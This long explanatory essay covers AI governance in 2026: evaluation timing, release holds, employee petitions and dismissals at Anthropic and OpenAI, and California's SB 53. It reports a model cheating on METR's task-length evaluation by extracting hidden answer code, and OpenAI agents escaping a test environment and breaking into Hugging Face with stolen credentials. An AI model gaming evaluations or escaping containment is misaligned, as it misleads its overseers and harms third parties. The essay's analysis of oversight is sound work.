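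Some work can't be automated, however. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has sections on red-teaming by experts and on a trial of how much the model helps with virology protocols. People also have to interpret automatic scores. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of its figures robust.

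Another reply is that testing starts well before the final version exists. This helps because staff who find a problem early have time to argue about it, but the model can change afterwards. Former OpenAI staff raised this objection in 2025, and the company answered that the versions it tested were basically identical to the ones it released. Outsiders can't easily check that. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks before the release.

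Developers also release models in stages. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, which let it learn from real use before it offered a model of that class to everyone in June. But it released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to the public on the same days as the matching Mythos models, with safeguards on Fable serving the purpose that a delay might have served.

Unlike 242 acres of landfill, a model can also be restricted after its release. Kelly recounts that in June 2026 the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ability to impose restrictions later is a good reason for a model to need less advance study than a highway. That reason is weaker when the harm is permanent, as when someone steals a model or publishes its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

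### Why release is an awkward trigger

An environmental review has a natural deadline because construction starts only after the agency signs a permit. A developer, however, starts using a model long before selling it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that during prerelease testing the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A model could therefore sabotage its developer's code, or a thief could steal the model, before the launch.

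Internal use may also be the more important source of risk if AI speeds up the development of its successors. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was much of the reason. For the underlying report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. The assessment was not tied to any release, which deals with the timing problem, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, leaving the public with little to examine.

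Developers also change their products after launch. Anthropic revised the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after releasing the models. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the earlier text described the "initial version" of one set of safeguards. The results of a test completed on 8 June might therefore not apply to the product customers were using a week later.

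Frequent updates make it hard to say what counts as a new model. Fully assessing every update would take up evaluators' time with small changes, but assessing only major releases would let a company reach the same abilities through a series of minor ones. Environmental review had a similar problem when agencies split large projects into pieces too small to need an impact statement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal work directly, including incidents and whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught. METR has done this twice, from February to March and from August to October 2026.

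### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic recently applied a delay at a much earlier point, before pretraining, which is the first and usually the longest stage of building a model. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had decided it needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The delay would last at least six weeks, mainly to improve the protection of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and no incident had prompted it.

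Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

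This was a costly step that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require, and nobody outside the company can hold it to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which is some evidence that a listed company can afford to wait, though investors may have had other reasons to buy. But a later start does not by itself give evaluators more time. If the company keeps its usual schedule after January, they will receive the near-final model six weeks later than planned and have the same number of days to test it. They will benefit only if the extra staff and better safeguards leave them fewer problems to find.

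Amodei's other proposal deals with internal use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days, as *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of waiting periods using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. These estimates depend heavily on the forecast's assumptions. A wait also gives safety staff some days with the new AI model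 before the rest of the company comes to rely on it, a benefit the forecast does not include.

### A fixed hold set against the interval between releases

Suppose a law required developers to hold each near-final model for 45 days before release, the length of one proposed access period for outside evaluators. If evaluators would otherwise have 14 days, equivalent to METR's ten business days, the law would add 31 days to each model's timetable. Anthropic released four models of the Mythos class between 7 April and 9 November 2026, an average of 72 days apart.

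If the company can work on the next model during the hold, every model comes out 31 days later, but the interval between releases remains 72 days. If work on the next model has to wait, the interval grows to 103 days.

| Length of hold | Days added | Interval if work continues | Interval if the next model waits | Releases a year if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 72 days | 72 days | 5.1 |
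| 28 days (20 business days) | 14 | 72 days | 86 days | 4.2 |
| 45 days | 31 | 72 days | 103 days | 3.5 |
| 90 days | 76 | 72 days | 148 days | 2.5 |
| 2.2 years (median impact statement in 2024) | 789 | 72 days | 861 days | 0.4 |

A 45-day hold would probably be closer to the first case, since Anthropic already develops several models at once. Developers would still lose a month of sales on each model, and a competitor not covered by the law would gain a month. A hold as long as an environmental impact statement takes would be unworkable, because even if work continued, the company would finish 11 newer models before it could release the first.

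The average also understates how busy evaluators would be. With 45-day holds and the same release dates, the holds for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 would have overlapped for 24 days, so the company would have needed more evaluators or given each model less attention.

The hardest part of the rule to write would be when the clock starts. METR's findings on the early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 came 47 days before the release. If the clock started with that snapshot, Anthropic could have met a 45-day requirement without delaying the release, even if it had changed the model a great deal in October. If every change restarted the clock, a company that found a flaw in week six would have a strong reason to leave it unfixed. A workable rule would have to restart the clock only for changes that could make the model more dangerous, and someone outside the product team would have to decide which changes qualify.

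A hold on a model's release gives evaluators more days to test. Outsiders could use those days to object, as they can with a draft environmental impact statement, only if the developer published its early findings at the start of the hold.

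## Petition, resignation and dismissal at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

No law gives safety staff at AI companies the power to delay a model, and in 2026 some of them appealed to the public instead. More than a thousand AI employees signed a petition in July. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September to warn that AI could kill everyone, and David Robinson left OpenAI in October and criticised its culture. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October, and two of them say the company objected to their contacts with outside safety groups. The public appeals drew a lot of attention but gave staff no say over any particular model.

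### A petition that executives could sign

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from employees of the leading AI companies, argues that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option of a slowdown but did not call for an immediate one.

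The petition had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number later rose to 1,171. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 of the signatories, about a third, were from OpenAI. They also write that Wang coined the term "pacing".

Employees seem to have faced very few consequences for signing. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so a manager could hardly treat signing as disloyal. California law also forbids employers from threatening to dismiss employees to control their political activity, which probably includes petitioning the government. The EPA, by contrast, put 139 signers of its employees' letter on leave within three days.

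Executives could sign the petition because it makes no requests of their companies. An evaluator who thinks a model due for release next month is unsafe can't cite the petition to oppose the launch. John Schulman, chief scientist at another AI company, Thinking Machines, commented that he would also like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved, but the petition does not commit them to that.

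### Coxon's resignation and the response in Congress

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in a post on X, writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity by leaving. On typical terms, none of it would have vested after four months, but he left only ten weeks before Anthropic's listing.

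Coxon's allegations spread rapidly on X. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes the reaction in Congress as broader than after earlier warnings from AI staff. Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for action, including a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a special House committee, and a pause on advanced AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the legislation for some time, so the bill did not originate with Coxon.

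House leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House was due to meet on only four more days before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility.

On 29 September OpenAI and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) describes the accord as the administration's answer to growing fears about AI. Coxon probably added to those fears, but so did a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers.

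Coxon was also due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines. This might not help someone like Coxon, who warned mainly about the race to build powerful AI rather than a particular violation.

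Two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported his warning without resigning. This was probably less risky than it sounds, because Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its share listing. Disclosing an unpublished test result would have been far riskier.

### Robinson's departure from OpenAI

Robinson had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule and wanted AI developers to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

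OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which repeats quotations from TechCrunch. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

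Robinson was unusually well placed to judge how OpenAI tests its models, yet he made this criticism in an essay after resigning. A company is unlikely to let the author of a system card say in it that the whole release schedule is too fast. Robinson had also worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, so on typical terms most of his first equity grant had vested. Because OpenAI had dropped its 2024 exit terms, he could publish the essay without risking that equity.

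### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, the outside testing group, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August.

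On 12 September Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Koch dates the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang to 1 October, two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals the same day. The three published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and another advisory body on 8 October, and each gave a separate account on X.

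| Researcher | Main work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can spot bad behaviour | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |
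| Balesni | Testing models for misaligned behaviour, and seeking an agreement between companies to keep their reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason for firing him orally, not in writing, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A tenured federal employee would have received specific written charges and a chance to answer them before being dismissed. Wang said she accidentally opened a sensitive email because an executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and that she told the executive within minutes.

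In the letter, the three also denied giving *The Information* material for a September article about new models whose reasoning might be harder to monitor. They mentioned rumours about a leaked memo to the board, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. They urged the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and write clear rules on how employees may work with safety organisations.

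### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI answered the letter on 9 October, saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

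OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the people who received it, or the policies the three violated. It may have good reasons for saying little, since a detailed account could reveal secrets or provoke a defamation claim, but it could publish the policies without either risk. Doing so would help settle the central disagreement. The researchers say OpenAI was still developing its rules on outside contacts during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI says its policies were clear.

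More details appeared in a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. OpenAI had briefly let Redwood in to examine the Hugging Face incident, so contact with its staff was not improper in itself. The disappearing messages make both sides' claims harder to check. Many people use them for ordinary privacy, but they also stop an employer from finding out what its staff disclosed.

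Koch sees a contradiction in OpenAI promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so. A company can sensibly allow approved disclosures and forbid others, which weakens the contradiction, but employees then need to know in advance which disclosures are allowed. Balesni says senior executives and board members knew about and supported his outside work. If so, even their approval did not make the limits clear to him.

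According to the House letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to explain the dismissals by 13 November and to say whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. As members of the minority party, they could not compel an answer. None of the three researchers appears to have sued by early December.

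### The rules on contact with outside evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, whose staff will work as "embedded assessors". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's September promise.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors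 can ask to speak to more people, that it has a process for responding to what they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A list is at least clearer than the rules Korbak describes. But an employee who is not on it can't confide in an Apollo assessor without the company finding out. The outside overseer at Millstone, by contrast, had free access to the site. OpenAI's arrangement also doesn't settle what an employee may say to a researcher at an organisation without an agreement, a question that was apparently part of the dispute over the Signal chats.

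### The dismissal in January

OpenAI had dismissed a more senior critic earlier in the year. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the company had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic material. OpenAI said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister said the discrimination allegation was completely false.

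The public evidence does not establish who is right. An employee's objection to a product and a complaint about the employee's conduct can arise independently, and dismissal soon after an objection does not prove retaliation. A court can examine the complaint, the investigation, and how the company treated others in similar cases, but only if the employee has a legal claim.

### What a dismissed employee can claim in California

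Employees in California work at will unless their contract provides otherwise, so OpenAI did not need a good reason to dismiss anyone. To challenge a dismissal, a former employee has to show that a particular law forbids the employer's real reason for it.

One route is the public-policy exception, which the California Supreme Court recognised in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980). The employee in that case said an oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. An employer that dismisses someone for a reason that violates a fundamental public policy may have to pay punitive damages as well as compensation for lost wages and emotional distress. The policy must be based on a constitution, statute or regulation.

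The court applied this rule to an internal safety advocate in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998). A quality inspector at an aircraft parts company said it had laid him off for objecting when it shipped parts that had failed inspection. The court let him sue because federal aviation safety regulations supplied the public policy. An AI evaluator could make a similar complaint about a model that had failed a test, but would struggle to find a regulation that required the model to pass.

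The other main route is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general law against whistleblower retaliation. It protects an employee who reports a suspected violation of a law or regulation to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The employee needs reasonable cause to suspect a violation but doesn't have to be right. The protection applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, unlike the First Amendment protection for government staff. It also covers employees who refuse to take part in a violation.

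Section 1102.5 would probably not help Korbak or Balesni if they were dismissed only for their contact with outside groups. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who explains that California's protection covers reports to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. The section also lets employers act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The two employees who warned about monitoring spoke to people inside the company, but they would have to connect poor monitoring to a suspected violation of law. A newer state law, SB 53, gives some AI safety staff broader protection.

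Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, as it does under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that employees do not have to prove the employer's stated reason false. Since 2024, employees also have a presumption in their favour if the employer punished them within 90 days of the report. Under the public-policy exception, however, the employee has to prove that the protected conduct was a substantial reason for the dismissal.

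An arbitration clause can keep all of this out of open court. Many US employers use these clauses, in which the employee agrees to take disputes to a private arbitrator, with no jury and usually no public hearing. California tried to stop employers from making them a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court blocked that law in 2023 because it conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act. An employee can still win, because state law requires a neutral arbitrator and adequate access to evidence, but the public might never see documents like the working drafts that emerged at the Westway trial. The clause does not bind the attorney general, who can still bring a case in court.

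### Why the leverage tends to work once

Scarce skills give AI researchers some protection that a fisheries biologist lacks. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo. Their experience elsewhere in the small field of AI safety makes it easier for them to find another job, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to take their advice. A company that wants to release a model quickly may even welcome an objector's departure. The researchers' bargaining power could also be temporary, because companies will depend less on any individual researcher if they automate AI research, as the petition's signatories expect.

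Savings and publicity are most useful to an employee who is ready to leave. An employee who criticises a release while still at the company risks salary, unvested equity and access to the work. After a resignation, the company has little left to take away, and the warning is more newsworthy. But the confidentiality terms still apply, and the former employee's knowledge soon becomes dated because developers release new models so often. By contrast, a federal biologist who loses an argument over one dam but stays in the job can object to the next one with full access to the plans.

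Collective action could give staff leverage they can use more than once. OpenAI's employees used it in 2023 to help bring Altman back, but that demand also protected the value of their shares. Most of them would be acting against their financial interests if they threatened to leave over a dangerous model, and the 2026 petition does not commit them to do so. After her dismissal, Wang urged OpenAI's remaining employees to take a stand, but there has been no public sign of a comparable threat.

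## California's SB 53 and the AI safety laws that followed

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to keep the promises in their safety frameworks. It also protects some of the staff who report dangers or broken promises. An evaluator can sue an employer for retaliation but cannot use the law to delay a model. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the developer's other duties. Rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union add faster incident reports, outside audits and protection for more people. Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House.

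### What a developer has to write down

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only one company, OpenAI, as publicly known to meet both tests. Others have probably met them since, as training runs have grown larger.

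The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to publish a safety framework on ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risk from using its own models internally. The company decides what to promise on each topic, but it must then comply with what it wrote.

The duty to comply is the most useful part of the law for safety staff. It gives an AI evaluator a legal rule to cite, as aviation regulations did for the inspector in *Green v. Ralee*. If a company promises a test in its framework and a manager skips it, the company has broken state law. But because the company can be fined for breaking a specific promise, its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague. The company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within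 30 days.

The company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, so the report may come too late for outsiders to object to the release. The report, which can be a system card, summarises the risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The company may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full text for five years. An attorney general could later demand that text, but it contains only what the company wrote for publication and may leave out the evaluators' original findings.

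Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries partly cover the period before a model's release. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

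Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most types of incident count only after someone has been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

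California's public records law exempts these reports to the state, along with covered employees' reports under SB 53, so the public cannot see them. Legislators feared that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a method for making a weapon, but the exemption also hides whether the state acted on a warning. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each publish an annual summary without names.

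### What staff may report, and to whom

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report such a danger even if no law has been broken, which addresses one of the complaints in the 2024 Right to Warn letter.

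A covered employee may report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, and the developer may not use a contract to prevent them from reporting it.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The San Francisco Public Press seems to have misread the law when it reported that employees are unprotected if they speak up before any harm occurs. The main difficulty is the number of deaths a danger must threaten before the law covers a report about it. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and an evaluator can seldom estimate the toll of a new kind of accident that precisely.

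A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. The law does not stop the company from trying to identify who made a report. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel but must meet a stricter test, reasonable cause, to be protected from retaliation.

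Employees who are not covered can still report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law.

### Four people and the definition of a covered employee

| Person | Protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law | Protected when reporting a breach of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who tests whether a model helps make biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
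| Pre-training researcher such as Jacob Coxon | Probably not | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| Contractor who attacks a model's safeguards | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | No, with the same exception |
| Employee of an outside testing group | Probably not | Not against the developer |

The evaluator is covered because of the kind of harm involved. A colleague who studies whether a chatbot worsens users' depression might not be, because those harms would occur separately rather than in a single incident.

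The definition is less clear about other staff. LawAI thinks it could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks, and that courts may have to decide. Most readings would exclude a researcher who helps build models. Even if Coxon had been a covered employee, his warning would not have been protected, because he posted it publicly on X.

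Contractors do much of the testing at AI companies, so their exclusion from SB 53's whistleblower protections matters. Someone who works full-time for one developer for years could argue that they are an employee, and California law presumes this unless the company proves otherwise. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to employers, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, suggests that developers review their contracts with outside workers for this reason.

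SB 53 doesn't specify who must employ a "covered employee", so a tester at METR could argue that they fit the definition. A court would probably disagree, because legislators deleted a separate clause about outside evaluators. Section 1102.5 mainly restrains a worker's own employer, but retaliation is more likely to come from the developer, which could enforce a confidentiality agreement or refuse to share its next model. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that such an agreement can forbid evaluators from warning a regulator about a danger the developer has ignored.

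### Telling an outside evaluator

SB 53 also does not protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR, because a private group is not a government authority, a supervisor or a colleague. If OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak for how he communicated with METR, as he says, SB 53 would not make that dismissal unlawful, even though his work on monitoring models probably made him a covered employee.

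The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, is part of the Commerce Department, so a covered employee could argue that it is a federal authority. SB 53 might therefore protect an employee who gave test results to the center but not one who gave the same results to METR. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress.

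A cautious employee could report to a manager or the attorney general before talking to an evaluator, but only the report would be protected. The developer could still dismiss the employee over the conversation if it could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done so even without the report.

### What legislators removed

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside audits and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 started out narrower, and legislators narrowed it again shortly before they passed it in September 2025. The table draws on analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) and the California Legislature (2025).

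| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who could report a danger | All employees and contractors | Covered employees |
| Outside evaluators | No contract could stop them from reporting to the authorities | No protection |
| Risk from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries |
| Outside testing | Length of access and any restrictions, published for each model | Extent of evaluators' involvement |
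| Release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Published reasons for the decision | No such duty |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it damaged property | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

The draft's clauses about testing and reasons would have helped safety staff in ways that whistleblower protection cannot. Developers would have had to disclose how long outside evaluators had with each model and, if they released a model despite a catastrophic risk, explain how they reached that decision. At Westway, the Army Corps of Engineers lost its permit because it had given no reason for changing its assessment.

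Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity if too many people had protection. Business groups also argued that California already protects staff who report illegal conduct, and that "danger" is too subjective a standard for research in which experts often disagree about risk. The objection is fair, but federal employees have had similar protection since 1978, and the Westway biologists also worked on a question that divided experts.

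### What an employee can sue for

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a state judge for a temporary order, which could give them their job back while the case continues. The judge must issue the order if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law, and must consider whether other staff would be afraid to speak without it. An appeal does not suspend the order. This process could be much faster than the Merit Systems Protection Board's, where dismissed EPA employees were still waiting after several months.

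The burden of proof works as it does under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, and an employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

It is less certain how much money employees could recover. Greenberg Traurig tells employers that employees can claim damages for any harm. But Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and that this invites lawsuits over what an employee can get. Employees can add claims under section 1102.5 and for wrongful dismissal, so they would probably recover something. For those paid largely in shares, the biggest question is whether they could recover unvested equity, which SB 53 does not mention either. The law also allows arbitration clauses, which a pending federal bill would void.

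An evaluator dismissed a week before a model's launch could therefore ask a judge for the job back, but could not ask the judge to delay the launch. If the developer had skipped a test its framework required, only the attorney general could sue over that, and the law's penalty is a fine.

### A week's revenue and a $1 million fine

A developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $9.6 million a week. The maximum fine for breaking its framework is $1 million per violation, about 10.4 per cent of that weekly revenue.

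Suppose the company saves a week by skipping a test it had promised. It gains only the revenue the new model adds that week, not the whole $9.6 million, because its older models would have kept selling. If launching early raises the week's revenue by more than 10.4 per cent, the company comes out ahead even if the attorney general wins the maximum fine. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would need an increase of only about 0.1 per cent. Under the earlier cap of $10 million, the company at the threshold would have had to more than double its revenue that week.

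One launch can involve several violations, such as a skipped test and a misleading statement about it. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and demands for documents, which may worry a company more than the fine. Business groups thought $1 million was too much for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Still, the penalty puts much less pressure on a company than Northeast Utilities faced when it could not restart its reactors without the regulator's approval.

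The penalty for retaliation is even smaller. According to LawAI, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation. A developer at the revenue threshold takes in that much in under eleven minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent than the fine.

### Enforcement in 2026

No fine under SB 53 had been publicly reported by early December 2026, although a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of several violations. The first allegation, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed it, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

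The later allegations are easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to satisfy the law and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

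The law would have protected an OpenAI evaluator who reported the missing tiers to a manager or the attorney general, and the evaluator could have cited the company's own promise. A year earlier, the complaint would have concerned only a voluntary policy.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents exposed a bigger weakness in SB 53. The law did not cover the incident, and Wiener considers the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). No deaths or injuries were reported, but the summer draft would probably have covered the incident because it included loss of control that damaged property. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

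Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on laws older than SB 53 when he sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, but not SB 53. The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

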